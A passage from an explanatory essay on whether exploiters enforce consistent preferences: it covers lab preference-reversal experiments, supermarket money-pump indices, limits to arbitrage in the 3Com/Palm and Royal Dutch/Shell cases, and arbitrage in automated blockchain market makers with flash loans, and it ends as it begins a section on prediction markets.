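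The direction of the conflicts changed more than their frequency. In the first auction, 27 of the 29 conflicts were of the usual kind, with the safer bet chosen and the long shot priced higher. By the fifth, ten were of the usual kind and eight were the opposite. This is a big change to a psychologist, because an even split could come from random mistakes but not from a bias in how people set prices. It makes little difference to an exploiter, who can run the trades in either direction and would have found 18 openings in 60.

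The subjects may also have been copying the auction price. In this type of auction, everyone sees the second-lowest of five prices, which is lower than most people's own. If people move towards it, their prices fall, and the price of the long shot falls furthest because opinions about it vary most. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned what they really preferred. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, call this the shaping hypothesis. They designed an experiment to distinguish it from learning, though they studied a different inconsistency, people's tendency to demand more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. They found direct evidence of shaping in repeated auctions for lotteries.

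In an experiment with coffee mugs, which the same economists cite in their 2007 paper, market experience brought buyers' and sellers' valuations together or pushed them apart depending on how the auction set its price. When groups of ten traded mugs at the second-highest bid or the second-lowest asking price, bids rose over time and asking prices fell. When the rules used the ninth price instead, bids fell and asking prices rose.

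Loomes and colleagues therefore used the middle price in their 2007 experiment, which removes the downward pull. They had 175 students trade in groups of five or seven, with six rounds of each auction. The long shot gave a 19% chance of £18 and the safer bet an 81% chance of £4. When choices were compared with selling prices, reversals of the usual kind fell from 49 in the first round to 42 in the sixth, while the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19, so the total hardly changed, from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the total went from 49 to 53.

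Over the same six rounds, the average gap between what students would pay for the long shot and what they would accept for it fell from £1.46 to £0.53, but trading in the market did not reduce their reversals. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people can learn from market feedback not to bargain when bargaining is pointless, but cannot learn from it that they have overvalued one bet relative to another. An exploiter could not have earned anything from the gap between buying and selling prices, since a person who asks more than he would pay trades less often.

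Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two further experiments with repeated auctions. They found little sign that people followed the market price, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after a bad outcome. They also found that a little market experience removed the usual reversals, but with more of it subjects began to make the opposite mistake. Like Chu and Chu's subjects, these subjects were reacting to losses, but their losses came from the bets, whether or not their answers were consistent. Someone who keeps lowering his price for a long shot because it keeps losing can lower it past the point where it is consistent with his choices.

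An exploiter is not the only thing that can make people consistent. Braga's review describes an experiment by Bohm in which finance students bid for real claims to a payment of 1,000 kronor in three months or 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. Only 15% of those who preferred the early payment bid more for the late one, and 18% of the others bid more for the early one. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who preferred the early payment priced the late one higher. Nobody had exploited the finance students, and they had bid only once. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, also report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. However, repeated trading without an exploiter is much less reliable at making people consistent than its defenders have sometimes claimed.

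### With and without an exploiter

The results are easier to compare if every kind of reversal counts equally, as it would for a trader, and if each figure is a share of all choices.

| Experiment | Exploiter? | Reversals at the start | Reversals at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Chu, first and third pairs | yes, repeatedly | 35% | 8% |
| Berg and colleagues, with the pump | yes, once per reversal | 40% | 27% |
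| Berg and colleagues, without the pump | no | 32% | 28% |
| Cox and Grether, second-price auction | no | 48% | 30% |
| Loomes and colleagues, selling prices | no | 34% | 35% |
| Loomes and colleagues, buying prices | no | 28% | 30% |

Preference reversals fell most where an exploiter repeatedly exploited the same inconsistency until it went away. But they fell by more percentage points among Cox and Grether's subjects with no exploiter than among Berg and colleagues' subjects with one. The two best-known claims, that markets cure reversals and that only an exploiter does, both look too simple. Only Berg and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a pump. The other comparisons are between experiments that used different bets, ways of setting prices and amounts of practice.

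An exploiter gives better feedback than a market. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money within minutes of giving inconsistent answers, only because the answers were inconsistent, and they could see exactly how it had happened. In an auction, people learn the price and whether they have sold. In the Loomes experiment, they did not even learn whether the bet would have won, because the experimenter played out only one decision at the end.

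These exploiters also had an unusually easy job. The subjects told the experimenter their choices and prices, so he did not have to discover them. He knew the trades in advance, he had the bets and the money, and the subjects were sitting in front of him. They had agreed to honour their answers, so they could not refuse a trade that looked suspicious. Loomes and colleagues remark that ordinary people meet transparent money pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and that they probably protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. Following such a rule does not make a person's preferences any more coherent.

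The agreement to honour stated prices may have made the laboratory pumps more profitable too. In the usual procedure, subjects state the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, and the experimenter then makes them buy the long shot at that price. Berg and colleagues got much the same results with a way of eliciting prices that avoids this problem. But in the first round of the 2007 experiment, the average student wanted £5.39 to sell the long shot and £3.49 to sell the safer bet, and would pay only £3.93 to buy the long shot. An exploiter who could sell the long shot at £5.39 would make £1.90 on each set of trades, while one who had to find a willing buyer would make 44 pence. These figures are averages over all the students, including the many who would have refused the swap, so they show only roughly how much an exploiter gains when subjects cannot refuse a trade.

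### What a trader could take from a supermarket shopper

Outside the laboratory, supermarkets record what people buy, although nobody asks shoppers for choices and prices that could be checked against each other. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used such records in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* to calculate how much an imaginary trader could extract from each household, an amount they call the money pump index.

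An invented household that buys only coffee and tea shows how it works.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | $10 | $8 |
| February | $1 | $2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | $10 | $8 |

In January, the household could have had the February basket for $8 and paid $10 for the January one, so it seems to prefer the January basket. In February it did the reverse. No single stable ranking of the baskets, on which more is better, fits both purchases. If x is the first basket and p the prices at which the household bought it, and x′ and p′ are the second basket and its prices, the amount a trader could extract is

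p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x).

Here that is ($10 − $8) + ($10 − $8) = $4. The index divides this by the household's total spending on the two baskets, so it is $4 / $20 = 20%. For a longer cycle, the formula adds the same kind of difference at each step.

The trader would earn the $4 by buying each basket in the month when it costs $8 and selling it to the household for the shop price of $10 in the month when the household buys it. To sell the January basket in January, he must have bought it earlier at prices like February's, so both the prices and the household's buying habits have to repeat. Echenique and colleagues call him "a fictional character" and take no position on whether such traders exist.

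In this example the household spends $20 with or without the trader, who only collects $4 that the shop would otherwise have kept. If the household does not mind which basket it has in which month, it could swap the two months' purchases itself and save the $4. The index can therefore measure a loss to ordinary shelf prices, even though its definition mentions an exploiter. A fixed menu of insurance plans can cause the same kind of loss. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) establishes a general link between the money that an arbitrageur could pump out of a consumer and how far the consumer falls short of maximising his own utility.

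The records covered two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. Echenique and colleagues divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and found that 395 of the households, or 80%, had made at least one pair of inconsistent purchases. But the average index for these inconsistencies was only about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213. The index was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

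Even $12.80 a month overstates what a trader could expect to make. The index applies only to periods in which the household was inconsistent, and the average household had about three inconsistent pairs out of a possible 325. If each pair covers two months and none overlap, the three pairs are worth about $77 over the two years, when the household spent more than $5,000 on food. The trader would have to use that $77 to pay for storage, delivery and getting the household's attention.

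Some of the money may not exist, because the records show shelf prices and shoppers sometimes paid less with coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors of that size could account for the inconsistencies, and could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. They acknowledge that their test tends to miss real inconsistency, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected rationality in only about 5% of cases. Changes in taste could also produce a positive index. Demand for ice cream peaks in summer, for example, but Echenique and colleagues found that inconsistencies were no larger between summer and the other seasons. This counts somewhat against the explanation, though seasonal price changes may hide a change in taste.

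The trader also has to detect cycles, and considering every possible one is a large task. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at those with two, three or four steps. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that the index's mean and median over all of a household's violations are computationally hard to calculate, which makes those versions impractical for large sets of supermarket data. They proposed using the maximum and minimum instead, which can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data.

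This difficulty is a bigger obstacle for an economist than for an exploiter, because an economist who wants to know how inconsistent a household typically is needs an average over its violations, while an exploiter needs only one good cycle. The maximum that Smeulders and colleagues propose is close to what he would look for. He would not need a clever algorithm in these data, since all but one of the inconsistent households were inconsistent over some pair of periods, and checking 325 pairs is trivial. Getting two years of a family's receipts is harder. He would then have to decide whether an inconsistency came from a coupon, a change of taste or a habit that would persist when the same prices returned.

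## What stops would-be exploiters in financial markets?

The imaginary trader in the supermarket records would have had to study a family's receipts for two years to earn about $77. Financial markets look much more promising for an exploiter because prices are public, the sums are large, and many professionals look for inconsistencies full time. These professionals practise arbitrage, which means buying at one price and selling at another to profit from the inconsistency. Yet economists have found inconsistent prices that were public and still lasted for months or years. They attribute this to limits to arbitrage, meaning the risks, costs and funding constraints that stop traders from removing the inconsistencies.

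### Arbitrage in the textbook and in practice

In the textbook version, arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk. The trader buys an asset in one market, simultaneously sells it at a higher price in another, and keeps the difference. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, show that even a simple trade needs capital and carries risk.

"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives an example with two futures contracts, which are agreements to deliver German government bonds at a later date for a price set now. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If the contracts are identical, a trader can buy in London, sell in Frankfurt and be sure of DM5,000 by the delivery date. But the exchanges first require deposits of DM3,000 and DM3,500, and the trader does not receive the DM5,000 until the prices converge or the delivery date arrives.

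Suppose the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same. The Frankfurt exchange charges the trader DM5,000 for his loss so far. He will get this back if he holds on, and the gap of DM10,000 makes the trade twice as attractive to anyone starting now. But he now needs DM11,500 for a position that he expected to tie up DM6,500. If he can't find the money, he must close the position and take the loss. The real contracts also had different trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so he could have lost money even with unlimited funds.

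A market with millions of small traders, each risking very little, would not have this problem, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that only a few specialists know enough about any one market to spot such a trade. They mostly use money from banks, endowments and wealthy individuals, who have only a limited understanding of the trades.

### Trading with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny's model has one asset, worth V, and three dates. Specialised arbitrageurs know V from the start, and by the third date everyone knows it, so the price is certain to be V. The other traders, called noise traders, act on mistaken beliefs. At the first date they undervalue the asset by S₁. By the second they either recognise its true value or become more pessimistic and undervalue it by a larger amount, S₂.

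There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total that people spend on it. At the first date noise traders spend V − S₁ and arbitrageurs spend D₁, which gives

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁.

If the noise traders become more pessimistic, the arbitrageurs put all the money they still have, F₂, into the asset:

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂.

How much they still have depends on F₁, the funds they started with, and on how much they have lost:

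F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁).

Here D₁(1 − p₂/p₁) is the arbitrageurs' loss between the first two dates, and a measures how their investors respond to it. If a is 0, investors replace all the money lost. If a is 1, funds fall by exactly the amount of the loss, and if a is greater than 1, investors also withdraw some of the remaining money.

Investors may have good reason to withdraw their money after an arbitrageur loses some of it. They do not know the asset's fundamental value, V, or how he trades, so they cannot tell bad luck from lack of skill. But they withdraw their money just when his trade has become more profitable.

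In the paper's example, V = 1, S₁ = 0.3, S₂ = 0.4, F₁ = 0.2 and a = 1.2. If the arbitrageurs think the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%, they invest everything at the first date, and the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. If the pessimism then deepens, the price falls to 0.7636 and their funds fall to 0.1636. They have lost 15% on the asset, and withdrawals bring the drop in their funds to 18%. They have to sell almost 4% of their holding, although anyone who buys at the new price and waits is certain to make 31%, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 0.90.

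Solving the same equations for other values of a separates the effect of the losses from that of the withdrawals. The table covers the case where the arbitrageurs invested everything at the first date.

| What investors do after a loss | a | Arbitrageurs' funds at the second date | Price at the second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it in full | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 1 | 0.171 | 0.771 |
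| Withdraw another 20 cents per dollar lost | 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 |
| Withdraw another $2 per dollar lost | 3 | 0 | 0.600 |

In the paper's own example, withdrawals lower the price by less than a cent. Most of the damage comes from losses that nobody replaces, which would also hurt a trader using only his own money. Withdrawals become decisive if investors react very strongly. In the last row, the arbitrageurs have nothing left, and the price is what it would be without them.

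Arbitrageurs who fear a further fall can keep some cash back. If they put the chance of deeper pessimism at 50%, they invest only 0.1743 at the first date. This lowers the first price to 0.8743, but if pessimism does deepen, they can buy more, and the second price is 0.7766. In this example, they end up selling into a falling market only if they put that chance below 39%. The model therefore explains why arbitrage fails in rare crises better than it explains why an ordinary mispricing lasts. Shleifer and Vishny say that arbitrageurs make money on average and generally move prices towards true values. Nor do Shleifer and Vishny conclude that markets always work worse when investors chase past returns, because if prices recover gradually, early gains bring in new money and speed up the recovery.

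"The Limits of Arbitrage" (1997) describes what happened when the shares of American commercial banks fell sharply in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialised in cheap shares bought heavily, but the shares kept falling. The funds lost most of their money and had to sell, and many did not survive to enjoy the very high returns that followed. A larger case was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that practised arbitrage on an unprecedented scale. It came close to bankruptcy in August and September 1998 when prices moved against it, and a group of major banks had to put in new capital.

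Some funds bar withdrawals for a year or more, and some traders have money that does not depend on last year's results. But Shleifer and Vishny argue that lenders can still demand repayment when the collateral loses value, and that after a large shock most specialists in a market have already committed their funds. Outsiders with spare money usually lack the experience to replace them.

The model also suggests that mispricing should be worst among volatile assets, where arbitrage is riskiest. *The limits of the limits of arbitrage* (Brav, Heaton and Li, 2010) tested this by sorting shares by how much their prices move for company-specific reasons. It found strong support among overpriced shares but none among underpriced ones. Traders can correct an underpriced share just by buying it, but to profit from an overpriced share they don't own, they must first borrow it, and this requirement matters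 a good deal.

### How mistaken traders can earn more

In the Shleifer–Vishny model, arbitrageurs may run out of money. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes another limit, noise trader risk, which applies even to traders who have enough money. Someone who bets against a mistaken crowd may have to sell before the crowd changes its mind, and its mistake may have grown by then.

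Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, for ever. One always costs 1. The other exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on demand. People invest when young and sell to the next generation when old. A fraction μ of them are noise traders, who misjudge the asset's future price by an amount ρ. This error varies from one generation to the next around an average of ρ*, with variance σ². If γ measures everyone's dislike of risk, the price is

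p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²).

The asset's fundamental value is 1. The second term is the effect of the current generation's mood, and the third is that of noise traders' average optimism. The last term is the discount buyers demand because they don't know what mood the next generation will be in when they sell. The dividend is certain, so the only source of risk is noise traders' changing opinions. According to the paper, noise traders "create their own space" because this risk keeps better-informed investors from betting heavily against them.

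Noise traders can even earn more on average than the investors who bet against them. The expected difference in their returns is

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²).

If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset and collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. The first part of the formula, ρ*, represents this gain. The second part represents two effects that lower their returns. Their optimism raises the price they pay, and they tend to buy when other noise traders are buying, so they often buy high and sell low. This second part shrinks as noise traders create more risk and as everyone becomes more averse to it.

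Noise traders therefore earn more only when they are moderately optimistic. Pessimists never earn more, and extreme optimists pay too much to do so. The formula can be positive only if γμσ is greater than (1 + r)². If γμσ is twice (1 + r)², noise traders earn more when ρ* is between about 0.27σ and 3.7σ.

De Long and colleagues show that noise traders have lower expected utility despite their higher average return, because they take more risk than they would choose if they understood it. They also warn that a few noise traders might become very rich while most end up poor, so a higher average return need not help noise traders survive in the long run.

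The informed investors in this model know what mistake the noise traders are making, know which trade to make against it, can borrow as much as they like and can always find a buyer or seller. All four conditions for an active exploiter seem to hold, yet the noise traders may earn more on average than the informed investors. The four conditions are therefore not enough when the exploiter has to wait for his profit and does not know what price he will get. De Long and colleagues point out that if the asset paid a known sum on a known final date, informed investors would want to trade unlimited amounts just before that date at any price other than that sum. A money pump is more like this case, because the exploiter receives a known fee with each swap.

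However, the noise traders' mistake is a false belief about future prices, so the result is only indirect evidence of how hard it is to profit from a preference cycle.

### 3Com and Palm

In the spring of 2000, the stock market offered a trade whose payoff and date were both nearly known. 3Com, a maker of computer networking equipment, owned Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. On 2 March, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said it planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year. They would receive about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, since its owner would also keep a stake in 3Com's remaining business, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

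Lamont and Thaler (2003) report in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that after the first day of trading, a Palm share cost $95.06 and a 3Com share cost $81.81. Each 3Com share came with 1.525 Palm shares, which were worth $145 at that price, so the rest of 3Com apparently had a value of minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the anomaly the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days. Lamont and Thaler found 18 American companies between 1996 and 2000 that, like 3Com, sold part of a subsidiary and planned to hand over the rest to their shareholders. Six of them clearly had negative implied values too.

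The trade was easy to identify. An arbitrageur would buy 3Com shares and short Palm by borrowing Palm shares and selling them. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, he would use the ones he received to repay the loan. But Palm shares were hard to borrow. 3Com could not lend the 95% it still owned, and small investors held many of the rest in accounts that were not set up for lending.

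Short sales grew slowly as shares became available. They amounted to 19% of the publicly traded shares at the first monthly count, 45% at the second and 148% at their peak in July. The total can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. The gap closed as short sales rose.

Options prices suggest that little profit was available. Options let a trader bet on a fall in Palm without borrowing the shares. On 17 March, when Palm traded at $55.25, a trader using November options to sell it could get only $39.12, or 29% less. Share prices that day implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $16.26 per share, but options prices implied a value of $1.56. Lamont made money on a few brief opportunities in options, though he and Thaler suspect that there was little more to make.

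Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the market made no mistake. Owners of the publicly traded Palm shares could lend them out, for annual fees of about 25% of their value in April and early May and about 50% later. The Palm shares inside 3Com could earn no such fees, so they were worth less. The handover of those shares was also uncertain, because it depended on a tax ruling and 3Com's board could cancel it. They also cite a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 84 companies whose remaining business had a negative implied value. In 30% of these cases, the prices never converged.

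This explains well why arbitrageurs did not close the gap, but it is less convincing about why people bought Palm. However many times a share is lent and resold, somebody has to own it at the end without lending it, and that person earns no lending fee. Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge this as the one remaining puzzle and suggest that such an owner may have thought the handover unlikely. Lamont and Thaler think it more plausible that many buyers did not know about the cheaper alternatives.

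Palm's buyers lost a lot of money. For the price of one Palm share at the end of the first day, an investor could have bought 1.16 shares of 3Com, which carried a claim to 1.77 Palm shares and a stake in everything else 3Com owned. From then until the day before the handover, Palm fell by 61% and 3Com by 17%.

The limits to arbitrage made these buyers' losses worse. They lost money at prices open to everyone, much like the employees who chose dominated insurance plans. If short sellers had been able to borrow more shares in March, Palm would have been cheaper and its buyers would have overpaid less.

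### Royal Dutch and Shell

The owners of 3Com had a rough date for the handover, but the owners of Royal Dutch Petroleum and Shell had none. The two companies pooled their cash flows in 1907 but remained separate, one Dutch and one British, each with its own shares. Since both shares were claims on the same money, the ratio of their prices should have stayed constant.

Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, studied pairs of "twin" stocks, which are claims on the same cash flows but trade mostly in different countries. They found that when the market where one twin traded most went up, that twin became more expensive relative to the other. Differences in investors' taxes explained only part of the pattern. The rest may reflect swings in mood in each country, or rational investors trading in markets that are not fully connected.

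Estimates differ on how much a trader could have made from such twins. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites research by Rosenthal and Young which found that transaction costs would have ruled out profitable trading in Royal Dutch/Shell and in Unilever, another pair, in the 1980s. *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009) studied 12 pairs between 1980 and 2002 and found that simple trading rules would have earned up to almost 10% a year more than the market risk justified, even after transaction costs and deposits. But the price gaps were very volatile, a trader could not know when they would close, and large losses were common.

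*The informational content of article publication* (Levy and Yagil, 2005) found that the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell shrank gradually after academics published studies of it, which suggests that traders learned from the studies, but the correction took nine years. The two companies announced a full merger in 2004 and completed it in 2005, partly because of the persistent gap, according to the pensions magazine Benefits Canada. An arbitrageur who had bought the cheaper stock in the 1980s and held it for a guaranteed payoff would have needed investors willing to wait about twenty years.

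### Why a money pump needs less capital

The arbitrageur in these cases has an open position. He has bought one thing and sold another, and he profits only if their prices converge before he has to close the position. The trader in the fruit example of the first section does not have to wait, because he takes a dollar with each swap and owes nothing afterwards.

| | 3Com and Palm | Royal Dutch and Shell | The agent with three fruits |
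|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | newspapers reported the gap | academics published studies of it | the trader must discover one agent's preferences |
| Design | buy 3Com, short Palm | buy the cheaper twin, short the dearer | offer the fruits in the order of the cycle |
| Capital | scarce shares to borrow, at high fees | enough to survive losses for an unknown time | two pieces of fruit |
| Access | a public exchange | public exchanges | the same agent, at least three times |
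| When the profit arrives | when the gap closes | when the gap closes, with no set date | at every swap |

If the gap between two shares widens, an arbitrageur who has already bet that it will close loses money, and his investors may leave even though the trade now offers a larger potential profit. If an agent's cyclic preferences become stronger, the fruit trader can charge more for the next swap and has no losses to explain to investors.

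The trader takes some risk, because the agent may change its mind halfway through the cycle of trades. He is then left with an apple and a pear when he began with a quince and a pear. But he keeps the dollar he has collected, and the most he can lose is the difference between what an apple and a quince would sell for elsewhere. That loss will not ruin him if he can sell either fruit at the market price.

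Some money pumps are riskier for the exploiter. If a subject in the preference-reversal experiments had walked out after buying the long shot, the experimenter would have had a 31% chance of owing him $16. The imaginary supermarket trader would also have an open position, since he has to buy groceries months before he sells them. Funding matters to both much as it does to an arbitrageur, though the sums are smaller.

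For a pump made up of complete swaps, capital is a minor obstacle, especially on blockchains, where a trader can borrow funds and repay them within a single transaction. It is harder for a trader to find and reach a pumpable agent than an arbitrage opportunity. Everyone could read the prices of Palm and 3Com in a newspaper, and a trader who understood the anomaly could have profited from any Palm share he managed to borrow. At the first day's prices, the publicly traded Palm shares cost over $900 million more than the same number of shares would have cost through 3Com. Agents' preferences aren't published, so the trader has to work them out separately for each agent and then keep that agent as a customer, for a reward that may be no more than a few dollars.

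A trader would need very little money to exploit a cycle once he had found it, but the cost of finding it may bring back the funding problem. If he has to study thousands of people to find a few worth exploiting, he must pay for the study first, and he can't be sure of getting the money back. Outside investors would find his skill as hard to judge as an arbitrageur's.

### Inconsistent prices and inconsistent people

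The market cases give good reason to doubt that a visible profit always attracts someone able to take it. The Palm anomaly was worth hundreds of millions of dollars and appeared in national newspapers, yet it lasted more than two months. If exploiters can be so slow in a market full of professionals, a person with a small, private inconsistency might well never meet one.

But prices can be inconsistent even when each agent's preferences are consistent. Suppose Dutch savers buy only Royal Dutch shares, because they know how to trade in Amsterdam, and British savers buy only Shell for a similar reason. If the Dutch become more optimistic about shares in general, Royal Dutch becomes too expensive relative to Shell. The inconsistency exists only between the two markets. An arbitrageur who buys Shell in London and sells Royal Dutch in Amsterdam gives British sellers a slightly higher price and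 Dutch buyers a slightly lower one. He makes money by connecting people who could not trade with each other, and they are better off for it, unlike the victim of a money pump.

Prices can also be consistent even when an investor's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose an investor prefers oil shares to bank shares, bank shares to technology shares, and technology shares to oil shares, and every few months he sells the shares he holds to buy the ones he prefers. He trades at the market price and is too small to affect it, so an arbitrageur who compares prices finds nothing to exploit. The investor still loses money to his broker's commissions.

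## What happens in automated markets where exploiting needs little capital?

On some blockchains, a trader with almost no money of their own can find inconsistent prices, then borrow what they need, trade, and repay the loan in one step. A blockchain is a shared public ledger that can run programs as well as record payments. Exchanges built from these programs publish their prices and trade with anyone at any hour, so all four conditions for an active exploiter are easy to meet.

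### Three exchange rates that multiply to more than one

An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of two assets, quotes a price from a formula, and trades with anyone who accepts it. Members of the public supply the assets and collect the trading fees. Once such a program is on the blockchain, not even its creator can change it (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022, *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*).

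In version 2 of the exchange Uniswap, a pool holds x units of one asset and y of another, and every trade must leave x·y the same, apart from fees. The price of the first asset is y/x, so it rises as people buy that asset from the pool.

Here is an invented example with ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and two tokens meant to be worth a dollar each, USDC and USDT. One pool holds 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 USDC, so its price for ether is 2,000 USDC. Another holds 1,000 ether and 2,060,000 USDT, which gives a price of 2,060 USDT. The last holds 2,000,000 of each dollar token and exchanges them one for one. For someone who goes from USDC to ether to USDT and back to USDC, the rates multiply to

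(1/2,000) × 2,060 × 1 = 1.03.

Each pool charges 0.3%, which reduces this to 1.03 × 0.997³, or about 1.021. A trader who swaps a very small sum therefore makes 2.1%. With a larger sum he makes a lower percentage, because each swap moves the price against him. The most profitable amount is about 6,857 USDC.

| Trade | Trader holds |
|---|---|
| Start | 6,857.00 USDC |
| USDC for ether | 3.4066 ether |
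| Ether for USDT | 6,972.80 USDT |
| USDT for USDC | 6,927.80 USDC |

The exploiter makes $70.80. He would have made $206 at the quoted rates with no fees, but fees take about $63 and price movement takes another $72. He would lose money if he started with more than about $13,800. The three pools hold about $12 million between them, so a 3% inconsistency in a lot of money can be worth very little to an exploiter. Fees also let small inconsistencies persist, because nobody can profit from this cycle until the rates multiply to more than about 1.009.

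A trader can keep charging the agent with three pieces of fruit because its preferences stay the same after every round. But each swap makes the pools' prices more consistent, and one round of swaps of the right size leaves no further profit.

*An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) searched for cycles among these three tokens on Uniswap between August 2020 and January 2021, and found many more when cryptocurrency prices were volatile. A pool's price changes only when someone trades with it, so a profitable cycle means that at least one pool's price is out of date. The profits can be tiny. *The Origins of MEV* (2026) gives a real example from the Polygon blockchain in which two swaps earned 24 cents.

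### A loan that lasts for one transaction

A blockchain transaction can contain several steps, and the network carries out either all of them or none. This allows lenders to offer flash loans, which the borrower takes out and repays within the same transaction. In the example above, the trader would borrow 6,857 USDC, make the three swaps, repay the loan and keep what was left. If the last swap left him unable to repay, the network would cancel everything, including the loan. The lender therefore needs no collateral and doesn't need to know who the borrower is.

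According to *Flashot* (2021), a start-up called Marble proposed flash loans in July 2018, and the lending service Aave was the first to offer them publicly. Uniswap's version 2 pools also make these loans for a fee, so an exploiter can borrow from the exchange whose prices he exploits.

In Skyrms's story about the bookie, a customer without gold needed a banker who believed in his prospects, but a flash lender doesn't need to believe in the borrower's. In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) analysed two attacks that returned more than 500,000% on what the attackers spent, a figure that mainly reflects how little of their own money they needed.

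The trader still has to pay network fees, and sometimes a fee for the loan. A flash loan also can't fund a trade that takes longer than one transaction, so it would not have helped the arbitrageurs who ran out of money while waiting for prices to converge.

### What the people who fund the pools lose

A pool's price can also differ from the price on an ordinary exchange, such as Binance. When the price of ether rises on Binance, the pool's price doesn't change until someone trades with the pool.

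Milionis and colleagues work through a case with no fees. A pool holds one coin and $1, so its price is $1. The price elsewhere then rises to $1.40, and an arbitrageur buys from the pool until its price matches. He gets 0.155 coins for 18.3 cents and sells them elsewhere for 21.7 cents. If the outside price then falls back to $1, he buys 0.155 coins there for 15.5 cents and sells them to the pool for 18.3 cents. He has made 6.2 cents in all, and the pool again holds one coin and $1.

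Unlike the victim of a money pump, the pool has as much money as before. But if its funders had made the same trades at outside prices, they would have 6.2 cents more. Milionis and colleagues call this difference loss-versus-rebalancing.

The general formula comes from adding up many small trades. If the outside price P rises by a small amount dP, the arbitrageur buys dx coins at an average price halfway between the old and the new one, and so makes ½·dx·dP. A pool with x·y = L² holds L/√P coins, so he buys L·dP/(2P^1.5) of them. Over a short time dt, (dP)² is σ²P²dt, where σ is the volatility of the price. His profit is therefore Lσ²√P/4 per unit of time. The pool is worth 2L√P, so its funders lose σ²/8 of its value per unit of time.

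With daily volatility of 5%, the loss is 0.03125% a day, or $312.50 on a pool worth $1 million. At that rate, liquidity providers would lose about 11% in a year.

Trading fees can offset these losses. In Uniswap's version 2 pool for ether and USDC, Milionis and colleagues found that fees exceeded the losses by about 8% of the pool's value a year between August 2021 and July 2022. But *Active Liquidity On Chain* (2026) cites measurements by Fritsch and Canidio in which the losses frequently exceeded the fees.

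The newest figures come from *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026), by Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues at Uniswap Labs and Columbia University. The paper compares the price of each trade with the price on Binance 15 seconds later, and counts fees as income. These are its results for four pools of ether and USDC from February to November 2025.

| Pool | Fee | Funders' gain or loss | Per $10,000 traded |
|---|---|---|---|
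| Version 2, Ethereum | 0.30% | +$901,955 | +$9.32 |
| Version 3, Ethereum | 0.05% | −$5,388,028 | −$1.15 |
| Version 3, Arbitrum | 0.05% | −$4,477,895 | −$0.73 |
| Version 4, Ethereum | 0.05% | −$3,054,024 | −$3.03 |

All five version 2 pools in the study made money for their funders, though two of the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a loss. Of the 21 newer pools with a 0.05% fee, 19 lost money. In the newer versions, funders can restrict their money to a range of prices, and some add money just before a trade and remove it within seconds. Funders who left their money in place generally did worse than the pool as a whole.

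These figures cover every trade, not only arbitrage. Someone who wants ether and compares prices will also buy from a pool when its price is too low. That buyer doesn't need to know the formula or have a plan, so a pool could lose money this way even without arbitrageurs. In practice, arbitrageurs probably buy most of the underpriced ether first.

The losses have also affected how people design these programs. *Active Liquidity On Chain* studies newer pools whose operators keep updating quotes to avoid selling at stale prices. The losses therefore create a kind of coherence pressure, though it acts through the people who build and fund the pools.

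### A Dutch book against a crowd

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares in the outcomes of future events. A YES share pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of three candidates must win an election, buying one YES share in each guarantees a payout of $1, so the three prices should add up to $1.

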